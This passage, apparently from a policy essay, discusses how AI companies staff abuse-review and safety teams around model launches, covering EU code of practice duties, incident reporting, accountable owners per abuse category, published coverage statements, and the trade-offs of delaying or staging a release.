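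The code requires resources "appropriate for the systemic risks" but sets no minimum number of staff. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, so ordinary fraud may well not count. Child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and public mental health are more likely to be covered, because the code lists them among the examples that companies must consider when they identify risks. Companies also have to monitor each model until they retire it, so some work on older models should continue during the next launch.

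Signatories also need people to handle serious incidents. If its model contributes to someone's death, a company has 10 days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report to the AI Office, or 15 days if the model contributes to serious harm to someone's health. Under the code, companies should look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media, so at least some of that work has to continue through a launch.

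The code also calls for an executive who runs research or products to be responsible for the risks this work creates, which supports OpenAI's case for bringing safety staff into its model teams. But a different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, should monitor how well the company manages those risks. If OpenAI follows this arrangement, its vice president of research and safety can't do the monitoring.

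Neither set of rules requires a separate owner for each kind of abuse. Ofcom wants one named person to be accountable for all illegal content, and that person could meet the duty while fraud got worse unnoticed. A company should name an owner for each category. The owner would have to agree before staff are moved off it, state in writing how much coverage they expected to lose, and be able to appeal to an executive who isn't responsible for the launch. X's safety teams might have benefited from having such a person at xAI. An owner who can only object will lose most arguments with a launch team, but the company could still compare the written estimate with what happened.

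After each launch, the company could publish a coverage statement showing, for each category, how many people moved, for how long, and what share of cases were closed on time before, during and after the launch. The statement should also include accuracy, measured by having a different person review a random sample of decisions. Otherwise, reviewers could meet the deadline by closing cases without reading them.

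Scammers would read the statement too, so the company should wait a few months before publishing it. If the company is worried about lawsuits, it could give the figures to a regulator or an auditor instead. That would be less useful to researchers but much better than nothing.

Anthropic already does something like this for its security goals. It has published that it postponed a study of extreme security measures, and how the study turned out. By October 2026, staff had built prototype environments and listed the controls the company needs. They had not concentrated on physical security, "in favor of other work". With a similar record for work on fraud or self-harm, outsiders could answer most of the questions they can't answer now.

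### Delaying the launch

If the next person would do more good in their usual job and there is no reserve, the company can release the model later. In the example, five people working for six weeks provide 30 person-weeks, which three people could provide in ten weeks. If the losses in the table are for six weeks, the company would lose 96 points by borrowing five people for six weeks and about 88 by borrowing three for ten, so a four-week delay would reduce the loss by only about eight points.

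A delay would help far more at a team close to its limit. In the backlog example, lending five reviewers for twelve weeks instead of ten for six would have prevented the queue. So a company should find out how much slack each team has before deciding whether to delay. A delay also helps only if managers use the extra time to borrow fewer people at a time. If they fill it with more features and tests, the abuse teams will be short of staff for longer.

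When a company delays a launch, customers go without a better and sometimes safer model, and competitors may release theirs first. The company feels these effects directly, but most people who lose money to an unreviewed scam will never know that a launch played a part. Managers will therefore tend to delay launches less often than they should.

A staged release can be a reasonable compromise. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the company starts with a small group of users and expands as it learns how they use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but a staged release also reduces the number of flagged conversations to review at first. The company can then wait to let in more users until the staff it borrowed have returned to their previous work.
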